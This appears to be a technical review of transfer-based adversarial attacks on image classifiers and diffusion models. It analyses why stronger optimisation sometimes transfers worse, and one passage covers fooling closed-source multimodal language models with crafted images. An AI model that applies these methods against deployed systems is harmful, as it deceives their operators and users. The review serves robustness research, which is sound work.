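If later steps make an adversarial example transfer worse, the earlier steps should be more valuable. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran I-FGSM on a ResNet-18 with one to five steps, ε = 16 and a step size of ε divided by the number of steps. Two steps were enough to fool the surrogate on every image, but examples made with four or more steps transferred worse than FGSM's.

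They propose that gradients near the original image transfer better than gradients further away. They argue that networks trained on the same photographs learn to rely on similar features of ordinary images. As the attack continues, the adversarial image becomes less like the training data, so the networks rely on increasingly different features. Late gradients then reflect features that matter mainly to the surrogate.

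To test this, Zhang and colleagues tried four schedules of decreasing step lengths, each scaled so that the steps added up to the budget ε. The table gives the step lengths each schedule would produce in a ten-step run and its reported average gain in transfer success over constant steps.

| Schedule | First step | Last step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.6 levels | 1.6 levels | – |
| Logarithmic | 2.4 levels | 0 levels | 2.66 points |
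| Linear | 2.9 levels | 0.3 levels | 2.75 points |
| Quadratic | 4.2 levels | 0.04 levels | 2.98 points |
| Exponential | 10.1 levels | 0.001 levels | 2.72 points |

All four schedules helped a little, but none matched FGSM or I-FGSM run for only a few steps. The gain hardly depended on the schedule. The exponential schedule gives about 63% of the budget to the first gradient, taken at the original image, and the logarithmic schedule gives it 15%, but they did almost equally well.

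The exponential schedule's first step moves each pixel by 10.1 levels, and all the remaining steps together can move it by at most 5.9. Every pixel therefore ends between 4.2 and 16 levels from its original value, on the same side as in the FGSM image. The two perturbations differ only in how far each pixel moves, yet FGSM's transfers better. Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the disappointing result, that the late steps are too small to achieve much, can't account for the shortfall against FGSM, which has no late steps. The later steps must have made transfer worse, either by pulling pixels back and shrinking the perturbation or by shifting it towards pixels that matter mainly to the surrogate.

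The final version of their attack reverses the schedule, so that the steps get longer, and uses two copies of the image. At each step, the attack does the following:

1. It computes the gradient at the first copy, the "decoy".
2. It adds this gradient to an average of all the gradients so far.
3. It moves the decoy by a sign step along the current gradient.
4. It moves the second copy, the "dual example", by a sign step of the same length along the average.

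The attack returns the dual example. The early steps are short, so the decoy stays near the original image for longer and the attack collects more gradients there. Adding the method to I-FGSM raised the average success rate by 19.4 percentage points, to 92.5%.

Some of this gain probably comes from accumulating gradients, as in MI-FGSM. Averaging past gradients gives the same sign as summing them, so the dual example moves along their running total. But the method clearly outperformed MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM, so where the attack collects its gradients probably matters too.

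Staying as close as possible to the original image was not the best choice, however. Among the increasing schedules, the exponential one performed worst and the logarithmic one best. If these schedules mirror the decreasing ones, the exponential schedule moves the decoy by only about 0.1 levels in the first five of ten steps, so those steps collect almost the same gradient, while the logarithmic schedule moves it up to about 5 levels. The best transfer therefore came from averaging gradients over a range of points, including some well away from the original image. This is consistent with the idea that early gradients transfer better, but it suggests that the variety of the points matters as well as their closeness to the original image.

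### Extra steps with accumulated gradients

Momentum prevents most of the early fall in transfer seen with I-FGSM, but transfer apparently still falls eventually. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared their own attack, DRAP, with many others, using ε = 4 and steps of 2 levels. They ran most of the attacks for 200 iterations, but limited MI-FGSM, PI-FGSM and CWA to ten for untargeted attacks because their performance deteriorates with more. CWA attacks several surrogates at once while looking for regions where their shared loss is flat.

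Zheng and colleagues mention this deterioration to explain their choice of a setting but give no figures, so its size is unclear. Dong and colleagues found that MI-FGSM's transfer stays high as the number of iterations grows, but they tested only up to ten iterations, so their finding is compatible with the deterioration.

Extra iterations could reduce transfer if gradients computed near the original image transfer better than later ones, because those early gradients make up a smaller share of the running total in a longer run. With steps of 2 levels and a budget of 4, a pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge of the box in two steps, so most later gradients come from images near the edge. With μ = 1, every normalised gradient has equal weight in the running total. The first two therefore make up a fifth of the total after ten iterations but only a hundredth after 200.

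Results for variance tuning also hint that a stronger optimiser can transfer worse. In the ten-step experiments by Wang and He, VMI-FGSM transferred far better than MI-FGSM. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, a variance-tuned attack that ran for 200 iterations had an average success rate of 24.2% over 31 targets, while MI-FGSM reached 30.1% with ten. Variance tuning may have lost its lead because of the longer run, or this version may have lacked momentum.

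Accumulating gradients over a long run doesn't always hurt transfer. DRAP makes 200 updates with μ = 1 and had an average success rate of 46.2%. It takes each gradient from a different surrogate, using 40 fine-tuned versions of each of five networks. It also searches for flat regions of the loss, but without that search its success rate was still 43.6%. This suggests that the harm in long runs comes from repeatedly using gradients from the same few networks, as one would expect if the attack were overfitting to them. However, DRAP also had many more surrogates than the other attacks, which used five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reusing networks.

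### Three causes that "overfitting" can cover

At least three problems can cause poor transfer, though authors often attribute it to overfitting. Suppose a perturbation in some direction crosses the surrogate's decision boundary after 3 levels and the target's after 5.

In the first case, the attack leaves this direction because another one raises the surrogate's loss faster. The target has no decision boundary nearby in the new direction, so the example fools only the surrogate. This is overfitting in the strict sense, because the attack fits features specific to the surrogate.

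In the second case, the attack has a good direction but its steps never shrink. Pixels jump back and forth across their best values, and many end close to where they began. The image might move only 4 levels in the useful direction, enough to fool the surrogate but not the target. Tao and colleagues emphasise this oscillation when explaining why I-FGSM transfers worse with more iterations.

In the third case, the attack stops as soon as it crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, just after 3 levels. It would have fooled the target if it had continued for another 2 levels.

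The three causes leave different traces:

| Cause | Surrogate loss | Target loss | Size of the perturbation | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate-specific features | Keeps rising | Levels off or falls | Can be large | Stop sooner or add surrogates |
| Oscillation | Stalls below its maximum | Stalls as well | Small, with many reversed steps | Shorten the later steps |
| Early stopping | Ends just past the boundary | Still rising when the attack stops | Small | Continue the attack |

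When an attack transfers badly, better optimisation should help if the cause is oscillation or early stopping, but make transfer worse if the attack is fitting features specific to the surrogate model. Only fitting surrogate-specific features counts against the claim that faster convergence predicts better transfer. Oscillation and early stopping support the claim, because in both cases poor optimisation causes the poor transfer.

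The evidence suggests that plain iterative attacks transfer worse mainly because they exploit features specific to the surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues ran their basic iterative attack for a fixed number of steps, so early stopping can't explain why it fooled one Inception v3 by a wide margin but mostly failed on another. Oscillation appears to play a smaller part. Zhang and colleagues tried shrinking the steps, which recovered no more than 3 points. In the AdaMI experiments on DenseNet-121, AdaGrad, which also shrinks its steps, gained 3.5 points over I-FGSM, while APGD, which adjusts them differently, lost 2.7. In the MDCS experiments, I-FGSM's transfer fell even with shorter steps. For C&W, and possibly AutoAttack, the more likely explanation is that the perturbation barely fools the surrogate.

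A difference in perturbation size still complicates most of these comparisons. One inexpensive test would remove it. Take a finished I-FGSM image x_adv, keep the direction in which each pixel moved, and extend every change to the full budget:

x_full = x + ε · sign(x_adv − x).

For any pixel that ended exactly where it began, the test could use the sign of the last gradient. With every pixel's change extended to the full size, the new image's perturbation is as large as FGSM's. If the new image transfers as well as FGSM's, I-FGSM transferred worse mainly because its perturbation was smaller, which could result from oscillation or early stopping. If it still transfers worse, the cause is the signs of the changes, which would suggest fitting to the surrogate. The test would also have to check the surrogate loss, since extending the changes could lower it.

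An experimenter could test whether AutoAttack stops too soon by continuing from its finished images with ordinary I-FGSM steps inside the same box. A rise in transfer during the first few steps would suggest that it does.

To test for oscillation, the experimenter would instead start from I-FGSM's last image, take further steps a tenth as long, and record the loss on both the surrogate and a target. If both losses rise, the original steps were too coarse. If the surrogate's loss rises while the target's falls, the attack is converging on something that the target doesn't share.

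## When does transfer need more optimisation rather than less?

A targeted example transfers only if the target model predicts the one wrong label that the attacker chose, whereas an untargeted attack on ImageNet can use whichever of the 999 wrong labels is easiest to reach. Because the targeted task is harder, targeted attacks can keep improving for hundreds of steps, while untargeted attacks often stop improving within ten.

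### Targeted attacks and the logit loss

A targeted attack keeps the box and the sign step but moves downhill on the loss for the chosen label t:

x_{i+1} = Clip( x_i − α · sign(∇J(x_i, t)) ).

Researchers used to run targeted attacks for 20 steps or fewer, as they did untargeted ones, and concluded that simple iterative methods hardly transfer. The best results at the time came from training extra networks for each target class. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, showed that much of the difficulty came from stopping too early. They ran attacks for 300 steps on 1,000 images, with ε = 16 and a step size of 2, both in pixel intensity levels. Each attack combined momentum, smoothing of the gradient across neighbouring pixels, and random resizing and padding of the image before computing each gradient.

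They also tried a different loss, the logit loss −z_t, where z_t is the logit of the chosen class. A logit is the raw score a network gives a class before softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The table shows how often the target model predicted the chosen class.

| Surrogate and target | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
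| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | Logit | 3.3% | 8.7% | 11.2% |

On DenseNet-121, the two losses were 2 points apart after 20 steps and 30 points apart after 300. With steps of 2 levels, a pixel can reach the edge of the box in eight steps, so the later gains probably come more from changing the directions of pixels than from moving them further. Other papers report similar results. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports a rise from 31.4% to 71.8% for the logit loss, averaged over five runs. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui et al., 2024) reports 70.0% for the logit loss and 44.9% for cross-entropy with 200 steps.

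Zhao and colleagues blame a fading gradient for the weakness of cross-entropy. If p_t is the probability that the surrogate gives to the chosen class, then

J = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j), so ∂J/∂z_t = −(1 − p_t).

At p_t = 0.5 this derivative is −0.5, and at p_t = 0.999 it is −0.001. The surrogate soon assigns the chosen class a probability close to 1, and then the gradient nearly vanishes. The derivative of the logit loss is always −1.

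A smaller gradient does not by itself weaken a sign step, which ignores the gradient's size. Writing out the full gradient with respect to the image shows what the sign step keeps:

∇J = −(1 − p_t) · ( ∇z_t − Σ_{j≠t} q_j ∇z_j ), where q_j = p_j/(1 − p_t).

The sign step discards the factor 1 − p_t but keeps the direction in the second bracket, which raises the chosen class's logit relative to the logits of the surrogate's next most probable classes. Fading can still do harm through momentum if the code does not normalise each gradient. A gradient from when p_t was 0.5 would then count about 500 times as much as one from when it was 0.999, so the late steps would mostly repeat the early ones.

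Saturation does seem to be the problem, whatever the exact mechanism. Zeng and colleagues also tested the Margin attack, which shrinks the logits before computing cross-entropy so that the probability approaches 1 more slowly. It reached 71.0% on DenseNet-121, about the same as the logit loss.

Zhao and colleagues tested a third loss, Po+Trip, which makes the gradient grow during the run. When they attacked several surrogates at once and tested on a network of a similar design, Po+Trip transferred more often than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% against 51.6%) but less often after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%). The early lead in transfer did not predict the final ranking here.

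The advantage of the logit loss also depends on how likely the model finds the chosen label for the clean image. When that label was already the second most likely, cross-entropy succeeded more often, at 89.9% against 83.8%. When it was the least likely of the 1,000, the logit loss succeeded more often, at 52.8% against 25.1%. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they tested 100 images on Google's commercial image-recognition service. Attacks with each loss removed the correct label from the service's answers for 51 images, but the logit loss produced the chosen label for 18 and cross-entropy for only 7.

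Changing the objective can improve transfer more than adding steps. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, going from 100 to 300 steps of cross-entropy raised success on DenseNet-121 by only 3.2 points. Zeng and colleagues ran cross-entropy for 160 steps, then spent ten fine-tuning steps on an objective that strengthens the features in a middle layer that support the target class and weakens those that support the original class. They also averaged the images from the fine-tuning steps. Success was 66.3%, compared with 44.9% for the unmodified attack with 200 steps.

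*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also changes the objective, but for much newer systems, commercial models that take both images and text. The attack alters one image so that its features in several open image encoders resemble those of a second image, in order to make the commercial model describe the second image. Earlier attacks of this kind mostly matched a single summary of the whole image, whereas this one also matches clusters of local features. The full attack, which also varies the image's brightness and colour during optimisation, transferred better than the earlier ones.

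### A test of speed on diffusion models

A method that does better after a fixed number of steps may have a better objective, or it may just converge sooner. Chen, Dong and Xie (2024) ran one of the few experiments that separate these explanations, in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model*. Latent diffusion models generate or edit images by gradually removing noise from a compressed version. People can protect a photograph by adding an adversarial perturbation that makes such a model produce poor edits of it.

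An earlier attack, AdvDM, does the following at each step:

1. It draws a random noise level from 1 to 1,000.
2. It adds that much noise to the compressed image and has the model predict the noise.
3. It takes a sign step that raises the error of the prediction.

Chen and colleagues treat the model at each noise level as a separate surrogate, and the complete editing process, which AdvDM never runs, as the target. Gradients are smaller at high noise levels in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the surrogate for most of their experiments. They take this as a sign that the loss is smoother at those levels, meaning its gradient changes less between nearby images. They therefore drew noise levels only from 800 to 900 and left the rest of AdvDM unchanged.

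The restricted attack did much more damage than the original attack after 40 steps. Chen and colleagues ran the original attack for up to 1,000 steps to check whether the restricted one was merely faster. They measured damage by FID, which in this experiment compares the generated images with the original ones, so a higher FID means a more effective attack.

| Noise levels | Steps | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | InstructPix2Pix |
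|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 164.3 | 195.8 | 130.4 |
| All | 40 | 166.9 | 213.7 | 180.0 |
| All | 500 | 170.7 | 226.0 | 185.1 |
| All | 1,000 | 173.8 | 230.7 | 184.9 |
| 800–900 | 40 | 202.6 | 251.6 | 188.6 |
| 800–900 | 500 | 243.9 | 279.8 | 192.9 |

Even with 25 times as many steps, the original attack did less damage than the restricted one on every model. The extra steps closed about a fifth of the gap on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a little over half on InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images from written instructions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the restricted attack's advantage did not come from faster convergence. The original attack was still improving, though slowly, on Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 1,000 steps, so it may not have fully converged there.

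More optimisation helped once the objective was better. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, increasing the steps from 40 to 500 raised the restricted attack's FID by 41 points and the original attack's by only 4.

The evidence that smoothness explains the difference is less complete, because noise levels also differ in other ways. For example, gradients from neighbouring high noise levels agree more with one another. To rule out that explanation, Chen and colleagues attacked one noise level at a time, and level 1,000 still gave an FID of 195.6, against 169.1 for level 500. But high noise levels also concern the coarse structure of an image more than its fine detail, and the experiment doesn't separate that from smoothness.

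The best objective also depends on what the target does with the image. In textual inversion, a user teaches the model a new word by training it further on a few pictures. Perturbations made at high noise levels disrupted this training less than those made at low noise levels.

Using the target model as the surrogate did not guarantee a good objective either. The restricted attack damaged the output of Stable Diffusion 2.1 more when the surrogate was version 1.4 (251.6) than when it was version 2.1 (202.1). Gradients in version 2.1 are large at all noise levels, and restricting the levels did not help on that model.

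### A new surrogate or a new view at every step

The long rise in transfer in the targeted experiments depended on random resizing and padding. Of the three techniques that Zhao and colleagues combined, this was the only one that gave substantial targeted transfer on its own. Momentum alone made little difference. It steadies the update but cannot add information about the target class that the surrogate's gradients lack.

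Gu and colleagues write the objective of such attacks as an average over random transformations T:

maximise the average over T of J(T(x + δ), y), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε.

An attack that draws a new transformation T at each step optimises a different function each time. A perturbation that works only at one exact size and position may raise the loss at one step and fail at the next, so the attack tends to keep changes that work under many transformations. According to Gu and colleagues, transforming the image more often improves transfer but slightly lowers white-box success, meaning the attack becomes worse at maximising the surrogate's loss on the untransformed image.

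DRAP, the attack by Zheng and colleagues, changes the network instead. It has 200 fine-tuned copies of five networks and uses each copy for one update, switching architecture every time. In the analogy with training, this is one pass through 200 examples instead of 200 passes through one. Zheng and colleagues argue that the variety also stops momentum from accumulating too much of the same gradient. This could explain why DRAP benefits from momentum over a long run while MI-FGSM, PI-FGSM and CWA do not.

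Transformations can achieve similar transfer without the extra networks. Zheng and colleagues also tested SIA, which applies different random transformations to different parts of the image. They ran SIA and I-FGSM on the five original networks. On ordinary convolutional networks, SIA's average success rate was 82.9%, compared with 80.3% for DRAP and 40.4% for I-FGSM. On transformers and related designs, SIA averaged 49.2%, DRAP 42.6% and I-FGSM 13.1%. All three attacks took 200 steps with the same budget, so the difference must come from what they optimised, or how, rather than from the number of steps.

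Even with varied surrogates, transfer does not always keep rising with more steps. *LGV* (2022) describes an attack that saves 40 sets of weights while one network continues training, then uses them as surrogates for I-FGSM. Success peaked at around 50 steps against targets from the ResNet family, but was already falling by then against Inception v1 and v3. Sampling many weights for one architecture can make an attack less dependent on particular weights, but presumably leaves it dependent on features specific to that architecture.

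### The surrogate has to resemble the target

Further optimisation helps transfer when the changes that improve the surrogate's objective also improve the target's. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the targeted success of cross-entropy attacks rose by 36 points between 20 and 100 steps when the ensemble of surrogates included networks similar to the target. Over the same steps, it rose by 12.5 points for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and did not rise for those from VGG-16 to ResNet-50. The ensemble also had more surrogates, which may account for part of its larger gain.

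Adversarial training can make different architectures resemble each other in this way. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, marked the pixels where a small change would noticeably raise or lower each network's loss. These maps overlapped between adversarially trained networks but had almost nothing in common between ordinary ones. They then compared ten-step PGD with OPS, an attack designed for transfer that transforms its inputs.

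| Surrogates and targets | Budget | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 to three ordinary networks | ε = 16 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 to three ordinary networks | ε = 4 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Between four adversarially trained networks | ε = 4 | 5.8% | 5.9% |

PGD matched OPS between adversarially trained networks, but mostly because OPS lost its advantage, and the 5.8% transfer rate is low in absolute terms. Even with the target's own gradients, PGD fooled these networks on only 14% to 42% of images. Averaged over the twelve pairs, its transfer rate was about 18% of its direct success rate. For comparison, PGD fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 every time and transferred to other ordinary networks 2.8% of the time.

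PGD fooled the adversarially trained surrogates almost three times as often as OPS did, 30.2% against 10.9% on average, but transferred no better, so the result does not show that stronger optimisation improved transfer. Because all the classifier tests used ten steps, they leave open whether a longer PGD run would transfer better between adversarially trained networks.

A robust surrogate can help against ordinary targets too. With ε = 16, PGD examples made on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that with such a large budget, some of this success may come from general damage to the image. This is less of a concern for targeted attacks, because damage alone rarely produces one chosen label. In the targeted tests by Zeng and colleagues, replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with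 a slightly robust one raised the logit attack's success from 9.1% to 26.1% on Inception-v3 and from 70.0% to 78.6% on DenseNet-121. On VGG-16, however, success fell from 61.9% to 55.9%.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches a classifier. The target was DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations. They varied only the purifier used to compute the attack's gradients, keeping the same classifier, budget of ε = 4 and 40 PGD steps. Examples made through a simple averaging filter succeeded every time against the system with that filter, but only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure. Examples made through a lighter diffusion purifier succeeded against DiffPure 63.6% of the time.

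## Why do speed and transfer sometimes part ways?

An attack's optimiser uses only the surrogate's gradients, so any change in the target's loss is a side effect. Write J_S(x) for the surrogate's loss at an image x and J_T(x) for the target's. By definition,

J_T(x) = J_S(x) − G(x), where the gap G(x) is J_S(x) − J_T(x).

Between any two moments of a run, it follows that

change in J_T = change in J_S − change in G.

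The optimiser controls the surrogate's loss directly, but it affects the gap between the surrogate's loss and the target's only indirectly, because the gap also depends on the image. If some steps raise the surrogate's loss by 2 and the gap by 0.5, the target's loss rises by 1.5. If they raise the gap by 3 instead, the target's loss falls by 1. Zheng and colleagues base their theory of transfer on the same split of the target's loss, and note that success on the surrogate alone cannot guarantee success on the target.

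### A model with two features

Suppose an attack can strengthen an image feature u that both the surrogate and the target use, or a feature v that only the surrogate uses, subject to u² + v² ≤ 1. The target's loss is u. The table compares two possible surrogates, each at a point before convergence and at its optimum.

| Surrogate's loss | Point (u, v) | Surrogate's loss there | Target's loss there | Gap |
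|---|---|---|---|---|
| u + 3v | (0.8, 0.6), unfinished | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| u + 3v | (0.32, 0.95), optimum | 3.16 | 0.32 | 2.8 |
| 3u + v | (0.6, 0.8), unfinished | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 3u + v | (0.95, 0.32), optimum | 3.16 | 0.95 | 2.2 |

Finishing the optimisation raises the surrogate's loss from 2.6 to 3.16 whether the surrogate relies mostly on v or mostly on u. But it lowers the target's loss by 0.48 in the first case and raises it by 0.35 in the second. An attacker therefore cannot tell from the surrogate's loss which case applies.

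The conflict arises because the two features share one limit. If u and v could each reach 1 independently, both surrogates would have their optimum at (1, 1), and finishing the optimisation would never hurt transfer. A real perturbation budget limits each pixel separately, but features share pixels. If brightening a pixel strengthens one feature and darkening it strengthens another, the attack can strengthen only one of them at that pixel.

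A shared limit also explains why transfer can rise and then fall within one run. An attack that starts at (0, 0) and increases u and v equally raises the target's loss until it reaches the limit at (0.71, 0.71). After that, it can increase v only by reducing u. If the attack uses the surrogate with loss u + 3v, this raises that loss from 2.83 to 3.16 but lowers the target's loss from 0.71 to 0.32.

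The choice of optimiser can matter in the same way. Sign steps change u and v equally because both have positive gradients. If the attack scales the point back to the limit after each step, sign steps stay at (0.71, 0.71), whereas ordinary gradient ascent reaches the optimum. Sign steps are therefore worse at maximising the surrogate's loss, but they transfer better when that loss is u + 3v (a target loss of 0.71 against 0.32) and worse when it is 3u + v (0.71 against 0.95). Stopping gradient ascent early would not help with u + 3v, because it moves straight from (0, 0) to the optimum and the target's loss never exceeds 0.32.

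### Gradient alignment

Real networks have no labelled shared and private features, so researchers compare gradients instead. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, define the similarity of two models at an image as the cosine of the angle between their loss gradients:

S(x) = ∇J_S(x) · ∇J_T(x) / (‖∇J_S(x)‖₂ ‖∇J_T(x)‖₂).

The alignment is 1 if both losses rise fastest in the same direction, 0 if the directions are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers measure it by computing both gradients at each image in a sample and averaging the cosines of the angles between them. In the model with two features, the alignment is 0.32 for the loss u + 3v and 0.95 for 3u + v. These values equal the target's losses at the two optima because, with linear losses and a round limit, the surrogate's optimum lies along its gradient.

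Ambra Demontis and colleagues found earlier that adversarial examples transfer better between models whose gradients are better aligned. Zhuolin Yang and colleagues then proved a lower bound on the probability of transfer, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues adapt that bound. It subtracts a penalty proportional to √(2 − 2S), where S is the lowest alignment between the two models' gradients over all the data. The square root is the distance between the two gradients at that lowest alignment, when both are scaled to length 1. The penalty disappears if the gradients point the same way for every image, but a few badly aligned images weaken the guarantee for all of them.

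For a sign step, a slightly different kind of agreement matters. If the target's loss is roughly linear, FGSM raises it by

ε × (sum of |∇J_T| over pixels where the signs agree − sum over pixels where they differ).

Suppose the signs of the two models' gradients agree on pixels that hold 55% of the target's total absolute gradient. FGSM then raises the target's loss by 55% − 45% = 10% of the increase it would get from using the target's own gradient. Over 150,000 pixel values, even that fraction can be enough to change the prediction.

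Alignment also trades off against smoothness, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues measure by the largest curvature of the surrogate's loss at an image. On a smooth loss, the gradient stays accurate further from where the attack computed it. When they trained surrogates on adversarial examples from two small image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, larger perturbations made the surrogates smoother but less aligned with ordinary targets. Transfer rose with small perturbations and fell with large ones, as it would if the gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of alignment only while the perturbations were small. This could explain why a slightly robust surrogate helped in most of the targeted tests by Zeng and colleagues.

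Data augmentation, such as training surrogates on blends of two images, lowered alignment and consistently worsened transfer. The augmentations that gave surrogates the best accuracy on new images produced the worst transfer, which weakens the analogy between transfer and generalisation in training. Differences like these arise before the attack begins and don't depend on the attacker's choice of optimiser.

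For a small step s from the image x_t, the target's loss changes by about ∇J_T(x_t) · s, so transfer depends on alignment along the whole path, not only at the original image. The earlier proposal that gradients near the original image transfer best means that alignment falls as the attack moves away. If so, a faster optimiser gains more from the well-aligned part of the path in its first steps, but it also reaches the badly aligned part sooner.

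### Flat regions of the surrogate's loss

An attacker cannot measure alignment with an unknown target, so several attacks optimise for flatness on the surrogate, meaning that the surrogate's loss stays high throughout a neighbourhood of the adversarial example. The idea comes from training, where networks whose loss is flat around the final weights often generalise better.

An adversarial example at a flatter maximum of the surrogate's loss might transfer better, even if that maximum is lower. Suppose one maximum has height 10 and falls by 4 per unit of distance, and another has height 8 and falls by 1 per unit. If the target's loss is the same landscape shifted by one unit, the target's losses at these two points are 6 and 7, so the flatter maximum transfers better. If the models are more alike, with a shift of less than two-thirds of a unit, the sharper maximum transfers better. An optimiser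 that finds the highest surrogate loss would reach the sharper maximum in either case.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, state the hypothesis as an assumption. Of two adversarial examples for the same image, the one whose neighbourhood has the smaller maximum gradient probably transfers better. Their attack, PGN (penalizing gradient norm), maximises the loss minus a multiple of the gradient's length. Optimising that penalty exactly would need second derivatives, so PGN approximates them at each step as follows:

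1. It picks a random point within 3ε of the current image, or 48 levels when ε = 16.
2. It computes the gradient there and takes a short step in the opposite direction.
3. It computes a second gradient at the new point and averages the two equally.
4. It repeats this for 20 random points and averages the results.
5. It uses this average as the gradient in an MI-FGSM step.

The change between the two gradients shows how the gradient's length varies along that direction. Subtracting part of this change from the first gradient penalises steepness and gives a weighted average of the two gradients.

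As with NI-FGSM, the effect depends on how the code scales gradients. Under the printed formula, the short step is so small that the two gradients would be almost identical, and PGN would just average gradients at random points. Ge and colleagues tested the penalty more directly in a separate experiment by adding it to two existing attacks. Average success on seven targets rose by 5.3 percentage points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM.

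NCS, short for neighborhood conditional sampling, comes from Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*. It maximises

(mean loss at nearby points) − λ · (standard deviation of the loss at those points).

At each step, NCS draws 20 points within 2ε of the image. It then shifts each point by up to 0.15ε in a direction meant to lower the objective, so that the attack has to succeed even at unfavourable points. NCS estimates that direction from the gradients of the two previous steps, so it needs no extra gradient evaluations.

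The standard deviation probably contributes little. Qiu and colleagues set λ to α/T, which is about 0.0006 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A point whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean then gets only 0.06% less weight in the gradient. Most of the benefit must come from averaging over a wide neighbourhood and from the shift. Transfer improved as they increased the shift to 0.15ε and dropped sharply at 0.2ε and above.

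In 2025, Tao and colleagues compared both attacks with MI-FGSM and RAP (reverse adversarial perturbation), using ResNet-34 as the surrogate and ε = 8. RAP is an older attack that repeatedly finds the nearby point that is worst for the attacker and raises the loss there. The gradient counts come from Qiu and colleagues and are for the attacks' original settings.

| Attack | Gradients per run | ResNet-34 (surrogate) | Inception-v3 | FID |
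|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 100% | 36.8% | 30.3 |
| RAP | 2,500 | 100% | 50.3% | 68.0 |
| PGN | 400 | 100% | 59.5% | 56.4 |
| NCS | 200 | 100% | 62.8% | 60.7 |

PGN and NCS transferred far better than MI-FGSM, but they also changed the images about twice as much, as measured by FID. These larger changes may explain some of the gain, but they cannot explain all the differences, because RAP changed the images most and transferred worst of the three flatness attacks.

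The ensemble results from the same paper fit the gap explanation well. When the attacks used three surrogates at once, EMI-FGSM's white-box success rate was 1.1 to 5.2 points higher than NCS's on each surrogate. Yet NCS fooled the target, ResNet-101, on 59.9% of images, compared with 47.5% for EMI-FGSM, so NCS lost much less of its success between the surrogates and the target.

Flatness predicts transfer fairly well across attacks. Qiu and colleagues ran nine attacks on 100 images and measured the loss slope, the average change in surrogate loss per unit of distance around each finished example. The slope's rank correlation with transfer was −0.90 on ResNet-50 and −0.87 on Inception-v3, where −1 would mean that the flatter attack always transferred better. They report correlations of −0.92 and −1 for the standard deviation of the loss, although the values they list give about −0.88 and −0.95.

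These correlations are high, but with only nine attacks they depend heavily on the extreme values. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, EMI-FGSM's loss slope was 0.369 and RAP's was 0.065, yet their transfer rates were nearly equal, at 79.1% and 79.6%. PGN's slope was higher than RAP's, at 0.100, but it transferred 89.4% of the time. The comparison does not list the surrogate loss each attack reached, and the attacks differ greatly in computation, so flatness may partly be a proxy for another factor.

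Speed still matters in these attacks. Zheng and colleagues note that seeking flatness in the first iterations can stop an attack from converging efficiently to images that fool the surrogate. RAP and their own attack, DRAP, therefore begin with ordinary optimisation and switch to seeking flatness later.

### Why flatness does not guarantee transfer

In a paper at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, challenge the belief that flatter examples necessarily transfer better. They prove an upper limit on the average squared gap between the two models' losses. It is the sum of three terms, in which δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖² the sum of its squared pixel changes:

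| Term | How it is built |
|---|---|
| Model difference | The squared gap on the clean image, plus a multiple of ‖δ‖² times the squared gradient of that gap |
| Slope | A multiple of ‖δ‖² times the squared gradient of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial example |
| Curvature | A multiple of ‖δ‖² times the summed sizes of the surrogate loss's second derivatives at the adversarial example |

Flatness, as Fan and colleagues use the word, reduces only the slope term. At the exact top of a narrow peak the slope is zero, but the curvature is large, so a small shift between models lowers the loss considerably. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with the function sin(x²), where the point with the smallest slope does not have the smallest sum of slope and curvature. The model-difference term does not depend on the perturbation's direction, so an optimiser can reduce it only by making the perturbation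 smaller.

Part of the disagreement is about what "flat" means. Fan and colleagues argue that earlier attacks penalise the gradient only at the adversarial example and so don't control curvature. But PGN is based on an assumption about the largest gradient in a whole neighbourhood, and it penalises the gradient at random points nearby. If gradients are small throughout a region, the curvature cannot be large across much of it. Fan and colleagues' own attack, TPA, also penalises gradients at random nearby points, so it is closer to PGN than they suggest.

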